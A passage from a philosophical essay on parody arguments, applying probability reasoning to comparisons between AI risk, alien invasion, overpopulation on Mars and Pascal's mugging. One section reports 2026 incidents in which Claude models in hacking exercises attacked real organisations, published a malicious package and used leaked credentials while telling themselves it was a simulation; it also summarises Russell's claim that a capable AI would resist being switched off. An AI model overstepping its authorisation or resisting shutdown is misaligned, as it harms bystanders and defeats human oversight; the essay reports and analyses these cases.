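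The argument for acting on an unprecedented risk also involves weighing, since it concludes that reducing the risk deserves priority. A parody of the whole argument therefore has to match the downsides of acting and the competing priorities, as well as the danger. But if a defender argues only that something terrible could happen and that people could make it less likely, a parody may fairly show that this is not enough to give the risk priority.

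### How far a parody should lower confidence

Even when a parody works, the person who hears it may be unsure about each of its parts. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.8 to an inference being good. She then hears a parody that uses the same inference, and gives a probability of 0.95 to its premises being true and 0.9 to its conclusion being false. She treats these three beliefs as independent. In the simplest case, a good inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so her three beliefs cannot all be true, though she had not noticed this before.

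Until now she gave the three together a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. She has to rule out that combination and keep the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The remaining combinations have a total probability of 1 − 0.684 = 0.316, and those in which the inference is good account for 0.8 − 0.684 = 0.116. Her new confidence in the inference is 0.116 ÷ 0.316, or about 0.37. The table compares this with two cases in which she has more doubts about the parody.

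| Case | Probability of the impossible combination | New confidence in the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers above | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684 | 0.116 ÷ 0.316 ≈ 0.37 |
| She is only 0.5 sure that the parody's conclusion is false | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.38 | 0.42 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.68 |
| The first numbers, but the parallel has only a 0.5 chance of holding | 0.684 × 0.5 = 0.342 | 0.458 ÷ 0.658 ≈ 0.70 |

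In the first case, her confidence in the parody's premises falls only to 0.84, and her confidence that its conclusion is false falls to 0.68. Her confidence in the inference falls most because she was least sure of it. In the last case, four beliefs cannot all be true, and she is least sure of the parallel. Her confidence in the parallel drops from 0.5 to about 0.24, so the conflict mostly weakens the parody, and her confidence in the inference falls only slightly.

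An inference that gives only a reason is safer still, because it can be good even when its premises are true and its conclusion is false. If, with the first numbers, the parody makes the awkward combination five times less likely instead of impossible, the combination's weight falls from 0.684 to about 0.137. The cases in which the inference is good then add up to 0.116 + 0.137 = 0.253, out of a total of 0.316 + 0.137 = 0.453, so her confidence in it falls to about 0.56 rather than 0.37.

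The assumption of independence will often be wrong. Someone who trusts an inference may therefore be less sure that the parody's conclusion is false, in which case the parody will persuade them less.

### Several arguments and several parodies

A person can lose confidence in an inference and still have good grounds for the conclusion. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having a certain disease. Three independent tests come back positive, and each result is three times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, which is a probability of 75 per cent. If the doctor then learns that one of the tests is positive for everybody, the odds fall to 9:9, or 50 per cent, which is still far above the original 10. Likewise, a parody that destroys one of three independent arguments lowers the probability of the conclusion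 but leaves the support from the other two.

Arguments that depend on each other are more vulnerable to parody. *A Defense of Analogy Inference as Sui generis* (Juthe, 2019) distinguishes separate arguments, each enough to defend a conclusion, from chains in which each argument supports the one before it. If a parody defeats one argument in a chain, everything that rested on that argument loses that support. Similarly, three tests on the same contaminated blood sample would not be independent. Even separate reasons don't always make a stronger case together. Alhambra imagines a couple who regard heat and rain as two reasons not to go for a walk, but who are tempted to go when light rain falls at the end of a very hot day.

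Critics often produce several parodies of the same argument. Govier holds that further cases add nothing to an *a priori* analogy, the kind that can use invented examples. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, thinks they do add something, but he offers this as an intuition and admits that readers may not share it. On the usual view of deductive arguments, a conclusion is only as acceptable as the premises of the best argument for it, and other arguments just make it harder to overturn. Botting thinks analogies are more like observations, each of which can make a conclusion more probable. But he acknowledges that people who judge a second case only by its likeness to the first are counting the first case twice, and that an argument shouldn't get stronger just because its author can imagine more cases.

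Juthe agrees that extra analogies can strengthen an argument, but not in the way that extra observations do. Every new white swan adds some support to the claim that swans are white, whereas a new similarity helps an analogy only if it is relevant to the conclusion. For example, the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that memory, like perception, needs no independent justification. His argument gains support from the fact that people are immediately aware of what they remember, as they are of what they perceive, but not from the fact that memory and perception are both functions of the brain. Once a comparison covers every relevant feature, further similarities add nothing, and a single relevant difference can undercut it.

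The same should be true of parodies. A second parody is valuable when it answers an objection to the first, as the devil parodies of Anselm did for the island parody, but ten parodies that all ignore the same relevant difference are hardly better than one. For example, the woman who thought a parallel had only a 0.5 chance of holding saw her confidence in the inference fall to 0.70. A second parody with the same numbers, whose parallel is open to a quite different doubt, lowers her confidence to about 0.57. If both parallels hold or fail together, because the same disputed difference affects both, the second parody lowers it only to 0.67.

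### Distrusting a whole style of argument

Some people distrust a whole style of argument because it has so often persuaded them, or others, of false things. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky's account seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. Reading other eccentric historians finally helped, because they were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology say.

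He defends this policy in terms of probability. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep his prior. This would be the case if he found 90 per cent of true theories convincing and 90 per cent of false ones too. For an archaeologist who finds 90 per cent of true theories convincing but only 9 per cent of false ones, being convinced multiplies the odds that a theory is true by ten. The policy doesn't refute the argument itself, and it can be right for one reader and wrong for another reader of the same book, depending on how well each can tell good arguments from bad.

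Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but within those limits he says he will refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right. His own reasoning doesn't support this, because someone who keeps a prior of 1 per cent still accepts a 1 per cent chance that the other person is right, and for some dangers that is a high risk.

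Alexander also acknowledges in the essay that this defence has a drawback. People who lack it are more likely to fall for pseudohistory or quack medicine, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, he complains that writers who ridiculed believers in Atlantis could have spared him a five-year "wild-goose-chase" by explaining what was wrong with the arguments.

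The harm the policy does depends on what it misses. *Rock is Strong*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses several stories by Alexander about rules that are almost always right. In one of them, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a cult of experts always says that it won't, which is right in 99.9 per cent of years. Suppose honest experts would raise the alarm in ten years out of a thousand, including the year of the eruption. The islanders would evacuate needlessly nine times if they listened to these experts, but they would all die if they listened to the cult.

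Mowshowitz partly defends such rules. In another story, a doctor tells every patient to take two aspirin and wait. Mowshowitz supposes that she sees 160,000 patients in forty years and misses three fatal cancers, one of which nobody could have prevented. To save the other two patients, she would have had to examine 80,000 people for each life, with the false alarms and unnecessary treatment that would bring, so her rule may be better than it looks.

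He is less tolerant of a columnist who condemns every idea that sounds ridiculous. It is safe to reject every perpetual-motion machine because they are physically impossible, but many ideas that sound ridiculous are true. In early 2020, one of these was the warning that a virus from Wuhan would soon send people into lockdown. Someone who wants to dismiss warnings of catastrophe as a class needs to know the base rate, or how often such warnings have been right.

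## The comparison with alien invasion

In June 2023, within days of the *Statement on AI Risk*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, applied the statement's reasoning to aliens. *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* argues that nobody can decisively refute a claim about the future, because something may be possible without being probable. Omaar therefore asks whether the signers' reasoning makes sense in another domain, rather than disputing their prediction.

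Many astronomers think intelligent life may well exist elsewhere, since there are billions of galaxies, each with perhaps billions of stars, and telescopes have found thousands of planets outside the solar system. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might roam space looking for planets to conquer. Yet countries still explore space, and no world leader proposes to give defence against aliens the same priority as preparing for pandemics. Omaar concludes that policymakers should not slow down AI either.

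The table sets the parody beside the argument for acting on an unprecedented risk. Brackets mark steps that the parallel needs but Omaar does not state.

| Step | AI | Aliens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI far more capable than people is possible and may come within decades. | Intelligent aliens probably exist. (They may arrive within decades.) |
| 2 | If it comes, it could wipe out humanity. | If they come, they could wipe out humanity. |
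| 3 | Nothing now known rules this out. | (Nothing now known rules this out.) |
| 4 | Action now can lower the chance that it happens. | (Action now can lower the chance that it happens.) |
| 5 | So reducing the risk deserves priority. | So defence against aliens deserves priority. |

Step 3 comes from a satirical dialogue that a new member posted on an internet forum in 2023. Its argument is that aliens may be on their way to destroy humanity, and that nobody can prove they aren't. One character, Doomer, protests that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Another, Muggle, answers, "Now you're getting it."

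The longest reply pointed out that climate forecasts also concern things that have not happened yet. It argued that dismissing a machine as fictional made no sense when somebody might build it in two to five years, and that even a 1 per cent risk of human extinction would be worth worrying about if there were a realistic path to that outcome. Another participant insisted that the burden of proof lay with anyone who thinks computers can have desires. Arguing over the burden of proof does little to settle the dispute, because each side can call the other's belief the extraordinary one. Asking whether there is a realistic path to extinction is more useful, because it gives a way to compare AI with aliens.

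### Comparing the premises

With the bracketed steps filled in, the two arguments use the same inference, so the parody's success depends on whether each premise about aliens is as well supported as its counterpart about AI.

The two arguments differ most at step 1. Omaar gives evidence only that aliens exist somewhere, which is a much weaker claim than that they may arrive within decades. Nothing makes an invasion more likely in this century than in the thirteenth. AI is different because people are trying to build it. Omaar reports that the signers point to rapid progress and a race between a few companies, but the parody has no equivalent of that race. The *Statement* doesn't mention the race either, so by Millican's standard a defender has to add it to the argument and support it. This is easy to do because the companies announce their aims in public.

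Omaar also mentions the rise in sightings of unidentified aircraft, which is the closest thing to a sign that aliens are approaching. The sightings would be evidence of aliens only if people were more likely to report them when aliens were around. Balloons, drones and better reporting would produce a rise even without aliens.

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the writer Richard Hanania multiplies probabilities to reach a 12 per cent chance that AI is an existential risk. Two further factors of 0.6 reduce this to about a 4 per cent chance that AI is an existential risk and people can do something about it. He says he has a similar problem with the idea that aliens have already visited Earth. Believers must hold that superintelligent aliens exist, that they want to come, and that the journey is physically possible and worth making. They must also hold that the aliens are clumsy enough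 to keep getting caught, though never too obviously.

Multiplying is reasonable in both cases, provided that each probability assumes the earlier claims are true, but the results can be very different. If each of the five claims about aliens had a probability of 0.1, the probability that all were true would be one in 100,000. Hanania's figure for AI, about 4 per cent, is more than 4,000 times larger. A government would hardly ignore a 4 per cent chance of a disease that would kill everyone if it could do something about it.

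Step 2 is at least as well supported for aliens as for AI. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post on threats of extinction and vast suffering, lists ways aliens could harm humanity, many drawn from how humans treat other species. Aliens might bring diseases, strip the planet for resources, or kill everyone through indifference or a misunderstanding. Any species that could travel between stars would also have far more advanced technology than humans.

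Omaar complains that the signers of the *Statement* offer no evidence, or even an explanation, of how AI would do such things. This is true of their single sentence, but other people had given explanations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), argues that researchers design machines to pursue fixed objectives, and that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. A sufficiently capable machine, he says, would prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its objective while off. Critics dispute this argument.

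The arguments differ again at step 4. People could probably do little against a fleet that had crossed interstellar space. The 2025 post rejects the comparison between AI and an alien species partly because humans will have chances to shape AI that they wouldn't get with an alien civilisation. So someone can reject the alien versions of steps 1 and 4 and still accept the AI versions, which means that Omaar's parody fails the test of equal premises against the full argument.

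The conclusions also don't match. The *Statement* asks governments to make the risk a priority, while Omaar ends by arguing that they should not slow AI down. A government could prioritize the risk by funding research, without slowing AI down.

### What the parody does refute

People sometimes argue from much less, saying only that experts think superintelligent AI is possible and that some of them fear it, and concluding that it should be a global priority. Omaar's parody succeeds against this shorter argument. Astronomers have respectable grounds for thinking that intelligent aliens exist, and Hawking was as eminent as anyone who signed the *Statement*. Russell mentions that Hawking also called for people to recognise the threat from AI, so anyone who cites Hawking on AI has to explain why his warning about aliens should count for less.

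The explanation has to come from the evidence behind the warning. No one, including Hawking, had ever observed an alien, whereas many of the researchers who fear AI study the systems and can say what they have seen. Without that evidence, their fear adds little. In September 2026, CBS News reported one researcher's estimate of the risk in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The number alone would not answer Omaar, because an astronomer could easily produce one for aliens. In another forum discussion, a critic imagined surveys of "alien experts" in which each estimate influences the next, until anyone with a low estimate looks absurd.

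The forum dialogue succeeds in a similar way against anyone who relies on step 3 alone. If that step were enough, every danger anyone could invent would deserve priority, including some that call for opposite actions. In another online argument, a commenter joked that a fleet of Vogons, the aliens who demolish the Earth in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might already be on its way. In that case, developing AI quickly could be humanity's only hope. If step 3 were enough, people should therefore both speed AI up and slow it down.

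### Is it absurd to prepare for aliens?

A parody also works only if the other side rejects its conclusion, and some scientists take the danger from aliens seriously. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that advertising humanity's existence was dangerous. In 2015, a group that included scientists and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Supporters of sending them reply that any civilisation able to reach Earth could already detect humanity's radio and television signals, so silence would not protect people. In 2017, some of these supporters sent a message to a star only about twelve light years away.

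The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people neglect the possibility that an artificial intelligence from another civilisation threatens humanity. He may be wrong, but it is not absurd to ask the question, or to hold a discussion before sending a message to other civilisations, and such a discussion costs very little. Spending as much on alien defence as on pandemics would be absurd.

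So whether the parody passes the third test depends on how strong the original argument's conclusion is. Someone who argues only that companies should test their AI systems before releasing them can accept an equally modest conclusion about aliens. The *Statement* puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and nearly all its signers would reject a matching conclusion about aliens. The parody therefore passes the third test against a conclusion that strong.

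The dispute over messages is also the part of the alien case that most resembles AI. In both cases, a few people with powerful equipment are doing something that might endanger everyone else. Scientists argue seriously about the messages, while hardly any of them want to build defences against an alien fleet. An alien invasion seems silly largely because nobody is doing anything to cause one, which isn't true of AI.

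### From 2023 to 2026

A parody can lose its force when circumstances change. The sceptic who compared the neighbour's fox to a wolf would need a different animal if wolves moved into the valley. The evidence about AI has changed since Omaar wrote, while the evidence about an alien invasion has not.

In June 2023, the case for step 2 consisted mostly of theoretical arguments like Russell's. By late 2026, AI systems had done real harm that nobody had asked for. In September of that year, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

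The model Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number that it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account at the main public repository for Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password or key that leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

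The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional one. It attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

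Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company, including a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

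In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A misconfiguration can't explain this, because the testers had left internet access on deliberately.

This is still a long way from extinction. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents it assessed in September that the models had coordinated with each other, tried to hide what they did, or pursued anything beyond the task. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. A sceptic could reasonably describe the incidents as cases of programs that were told to attack computers and attacked the wrong ones.

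The incidents shouldn't change anyone's estimate for alien invasion. How far they should raise an estimate for AI catastrophe depends on how much more likely they were if that larger danger is real. Suppose a woman gave AI catastrophe a probability of 2 per cent in 2023. If she thinks such incidents are twice as likely if the danger is real as they would be otherwise, her estimate rises to about 4 per cent. If she thinks they are five times as likely, it rises to about 9 per cent. If she thinks they are equally likely either way, because she would expect them from any powerful and badly supervised software, it stays at 2 per cent.

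Critics of the warnings can also point to evidence on their side. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report.

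This supports Omaar's view that AI was not about to destroy humanity, at least for these models. But their limited capability offers little long-term reassurance, because the companies are working to make models more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR also looked at whether AI was starting to speed up the research that produces more capable AI. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. There has been no comparable warning sign of an alien invasion.

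New evidence also bears on step 4. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. These results suggest that developers can make the behaviour less common, although the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation.

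Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. So it is possible to act on the risk, but it is harder to know whether such action works. Cotra describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent, and says it is hard to tell whether training makes models safer or just teaches them to do well on the tests.

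The evidence since 2023 has widened the difference between the premises, but the shorter argument, which appeals to possibility and expert fear, still fails.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become unpleasantly overcrowded one day, but nobody thinks governments should start planning for it. The parody refutes the idea that every problem that could arise in the distant future deserves attention now.

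Russell replies that when to start work depends on how far off the problem is and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. Work on a problem fifty years away can wait forty years if the solution takes ten, but it is already ten years late if the solution takes sixty.

People could safely put off dealing with overpopulation on Mars because they would see it coming long in advance. They would first have to settle there, and the settlement would have to grow for a long time before it was crowded. If it became too crowded, the settlers could stop others from coming. Ng's comparison works against a warning about AI only if people would also see the danger from AI early and have similar time to respond, which is disputed and which the comparison doesn't settle.

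The asteroid comparison also has a weakness, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit but nobody can calculate when superintelligent AI will arrive, or whether it will. The comparison shows that a distant date is not enough to justify waiting, but it is not evidence that AI will cause a disaster.

Russell also objects that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas a huge effort is going into making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This version includes people working towards the risky outcome, but it makes the danger too obvious. Everyone agrees that people need air, while many researchers deny that AI needs whatever Russell thinks is missing. Someone can therefore condemn the trip to Mars and still approve of AI research, so Russell's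 version fails the test of equal premises.

His comparison also fits less well than it did in 2019, when he could complain that people gave very little thought to what would happen if AI research succeeded. By 2026, companies were publishing long risk reports and outside organisations were reviewing them. That may be far too little, but it is more preparation than in his comparison, where nobody planning the trip has considered the need for air.

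### Aliens as a reason to prepare

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell uses aliens to argue for taking AI seriously. As TIME retells the story, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The story of the aliens' email parodies the view that people can ignore superhuman AI because it is decades away. By the same reasoning, they could ignore the email, which nobody would accept. The parody works well against that view because both arguments move from "not for decades" to "no need to think about it". But it gives no reason to believe that superhuman AI will come in thirty to fifty years. In the story, the aliens themselves say when they are coming, while forecasts about AI come from people who may be mistaken or may profit from exaggerating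 what they can build.

Another difference favours Russell. The aliens will come whatever people do, whereas superhuman AI will arrive only if somebody builds it. *TIME* observes that Russell himself spent the first half of his career hastening its arrival. Because people are building AI themselves, they have more ways to prepare for it, including the option of stopping.

Scott Alexander uses aliens against a different argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and thought society should go ahead with developing AI. Alexander reads this as an example of the safe uncertainty fallacy, his term for reasoning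 from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine".

Suppose, he says, that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that there was nothing to worry about. If Cowen's argument is just the fallacy, this parody passes all three tests, because it makes the same inference from the same kind of ignorance and reaches a conclusion nobody would accept.

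Cowen could answer that his argument doesn't rest on ignorance alone. He also said that going ahead with fire was good on balance, and we have no similarly encouraging experience with starships. This difference would be relevant, and it would make the dispute one about base rates. Cowen would then have to explain why AI belongs with fire and the printing press, and he could no longer say that nobody knows anything about how AI will turn out.

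Alexander also considers reading Cowen as arguing that extinction must be unlikely because it is just one possibility among many. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want to buy uranium, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists 99 harmless possibilities and one deadly one, and treats them as equally likely, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. But the result depends on how the list divides the possibilities. Splitting the deadly one into 33 ways of killing everyone, and counting each equally, would raise the chance to 33 in 132, or 25 per cent.

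Alexander's rule for total uncertainty has a similar problem. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. The rule therefore gives a 50 per cent chance that the starship will kill everyone. But someone equally ignorant could ask whether the ship will kill everyone, trade with them or fly past, and give each answer a probability of one third. If counting possibilities can't show that the ship is safe, it can't show that the danger is 50 per cent either. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 per cent, but he says he reached that figure by thinking about the question at length, so it doesn't depend on this rule.

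He also rejects the idea that a danger has no chance of happening until someone proves it could. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he says, doctors told everyone to relax because they had found no studies showing that the new virus spread between people, though they also had no evidence that it couldn't. The alarmist in the forum dialogue makes the reverse argument, that people should prepare for aliens because nobody has proved they aren't coming. Both the doctors and the alarmist needed to estimate how likely the danger was, and a lack of proof wasn't enough to do that.

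Omaar and Alexander reach opposite conclusions about aliens because only in Alexander's example has an alien ship been seen approaching. Without that sighting, an invasion is one of countless things that nobody can rule out. Once the ship was seen, governments would drop almost everything else to deal with it, even though they would still know nothing about what the aliens wanted.

Alexander complains that Cowen never gives a probability for his "distant possibility". It could mean 1 per cent, or the 5 to 10 per cent that Alexander cites as the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers. Even 1 per cent would be a high chance of human extinction by the standards governments apply to other dangers. If Cowen meant one in a billion, a case for acting would have to depend almost entirely on how much humanity stands to lose.

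## The comparison with Pascal's mugging

A warning that depends almost entirely on how much humanity stands to lose is open to a different parody from the one about aliens. Critics call such a warning a Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a mathematician to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. The mathematician hardly believes the promise, but he calculates that the reward is large enough to make paying worthwhile.

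His calculation uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a £2 raffle ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £300, the expected value of the prize is £3, so the ticket is worth £1 more than it costs. Someone who bought a ticket in each of a thousand such raffles would spend £2,000 and win about £3,000. The same calculation looks much less sensible when the chance of winning is so small that nobody would live to see a win.

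### Pascal's wager and the many gods

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that God exists. If God exists, a believer gains an eternity of happiness. If not, the believer loses some pleasures and free time. Let p be the probability that God exists and c the value of what a believer loses. The expected value of believing is p × ∞ − c, which is infinite for any p above zero. Someone who puts the probability at one in a trillion therefore has as much reason to believe as someone who puts it at one in two.

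Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. The philosopher Craig Duncan cites this remark in a paper on the "many-gods objection". The objection is a parody argument that keeps Pascal's reasoning but replaces his god with another. The premise that this other god might exist is as good as Pascal's, because Pascal needs only a chance above zero. Nobody can act on both conclusions if each god punishes the other's followers.

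The rival can be a god that nobody worships, or something other than a god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions machines that give everyone infinite pleasure whatever they believe, and a "perverse master", a god who punishes people who wager on him and rewards those who don't.

Defenders of the wager complain that critics have invented some of these gods just to make their objection. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack 2012) offers a defence along these lines. A god invented for an argument surely deserves a lower probability than one with a billion believers. But in Pascal's calculation a lower probability changes nothing, since a trillionth of infinity is still infinity. Defenders have to add and justify another rule, perhaps that people should choose the most probable of several infinite rewards. Duncan thinks that the usual,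 ambitious form of the objection fails but that a more modest form still defeats the standard wager.

### The catastrophe argument

In 1999 the philosopher Neil Manson turned the many-gods objection against a style of environmental argument. The "catastrophe argument", as he called it, is that people should give up any activity that might conceivably lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell 2004) sets out the version from a later paper of Manson's. He finds three parts in every precautionary principle. The damage condition describes the harm, the knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about whether the activity would cause it, and the remedy is what they should do. In the version he attacks, the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is as weak as it could be, requiring only that, for all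 anyone knows, the activity could cause the harm.

Manson objects that, for all anyone knows, the precaution could cause a catastrophe too. Suppose someone argues that people must stop burning fossil fuels because doing so might conceivably end humanity. Stopping might conceivably wreck the world economy, which might lead to a nuclear war and a nuclear winter that ended humanity instead. The principle then forbids people both to burn fossil fuels and to stop burning them.

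This is an objection to leaving out the evidence, so it doesn't affect the ordinary case for cutting emissions, which relies on a great deal of evidence about what emissions do. Turner and Hartzell point out a problem with the obvious repair. If the knowledge condition is too strict, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it.

The premise that nothing now known rules out an AI catastrophe is the weakest kind of knowledge condition, so Manson's objection applies to it, as the joke about the Vogon fleet illustrated. A defender needs evidence that a catastrophe caused by AI is more probable than one that only AI could prevent.

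### Two muggers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, removed the infinite rewards from the wager in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). Infinite rewards cause trouble throughout mathematics, so a reader might otherwise blame them for everything that goes wrong with the wager. Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who says, in effect, "Give me five dollars, or I'll use magic powers from outside this world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people."

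The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each raised to the power of the next. The mugger's number has one more arrow and is vastly larger, but it is finite.

Some formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. This penalty doesn't protect anyone from the mugger, because he can describe his number in a few symbols. As he adds arrows, the number of victims grows far faster than the probability of his story shrinks. The many-gods objection is also harder to apply here than to Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky says infinite amounts are all the same size, so it is easy to claim that they cancel out. But finite amounts cancel only if the probabilities match exactly.

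A person would ignore the stranger's threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI that chose its actions by this kind of calculation might let the threat override everything else, including the fate of the Earth. He had no solution, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

One reader asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely than paying would. For all anyone knows, typing a certain string of letters could kill as many people. Another replied that people tend to keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that makes the deaths even slightly less likely when the victim pays, the number of lives at stake is so large that paying has the higher expected value.

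*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue set in a dark alley. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring back ten times the money tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses. When pressed, he admits there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his promise, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses again because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

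Then the mugger claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has such powers and would use them to keep any promise he made that night at one in 10 quadrillion. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore have an expected value of one day, the same as the wallet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which raises the expected value to 100 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

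Pascal reasons better about the mugger's offer of money than about his offer of happy days by magic. When the mugger offers more money, Pascal lowers the probability that he will deliver it. When the mugger offers a hundred times as many happy days, Pascal leaves the probability unchanged, having already agreed to a single figure for any promise "however extravagantly generous". If he had divided the probability by 100 as well, the expected gain would still have been one day and he would have had no reason to pay. But it's hard to see why he must always lower the probability in proportion to the offer. To be safe from every offer, he would have to hold that a promise a trillion times larger is always at least a trillion times less likely to be true.

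### The parody and its target

The table sets Bostrom's version beside an argument for working on AI safety, the attempt to prevent AI from causing catastrophes.

| Step | The mugger | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pascal could gain 1,000 quadrillion happy days. | Humanity could lose everyone alive and everyone who might live later. |
| 2 | There is some chance that handing over the wallet secures the gain. | There is some chance that one person's work prevents the loss. |
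| 3 | Multiplied by the gain, that chance is worth more than the wallet. | Multiplied by the loss, that chance is worth more than whatever else the person could do. |
| 4 | People should do whatever has the highest expected value. | The same. |
| 5 | So Pascal should hand over the wallet. | So the person should work on AI safety. |

The argument about AI and the mugger's argument use the same inference and the same step 4. The stakes in step 1 are real for AI and fantastical for the mugger, but the parody would work just as well if the mugger promised to prevent human extinction. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the chance in step 2 is as small, and as poorly supported, for AI as for the mugger.

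In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, published in Philosophy Now, Derek Leben argues that any plausible risk of an infinite loss from AI outweighs the finite gains. The parody works well against this argument unless "plausible" excludes the mugger's threat. In that case, the threat is excluded because it lacks whatever makes a risk plausible.

A few people accept the parody's conclusion. One contributor to an online discussion, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, accepts a moral form of Pascal's wager but suspects that people who maximise expected value can escape the mugging. A mugging needs another agent acting strategically to get something. Bostrom's mugger asks for Pascal's probability before choosing the reward, which an asteroid or a flaw in a computer program can't do.

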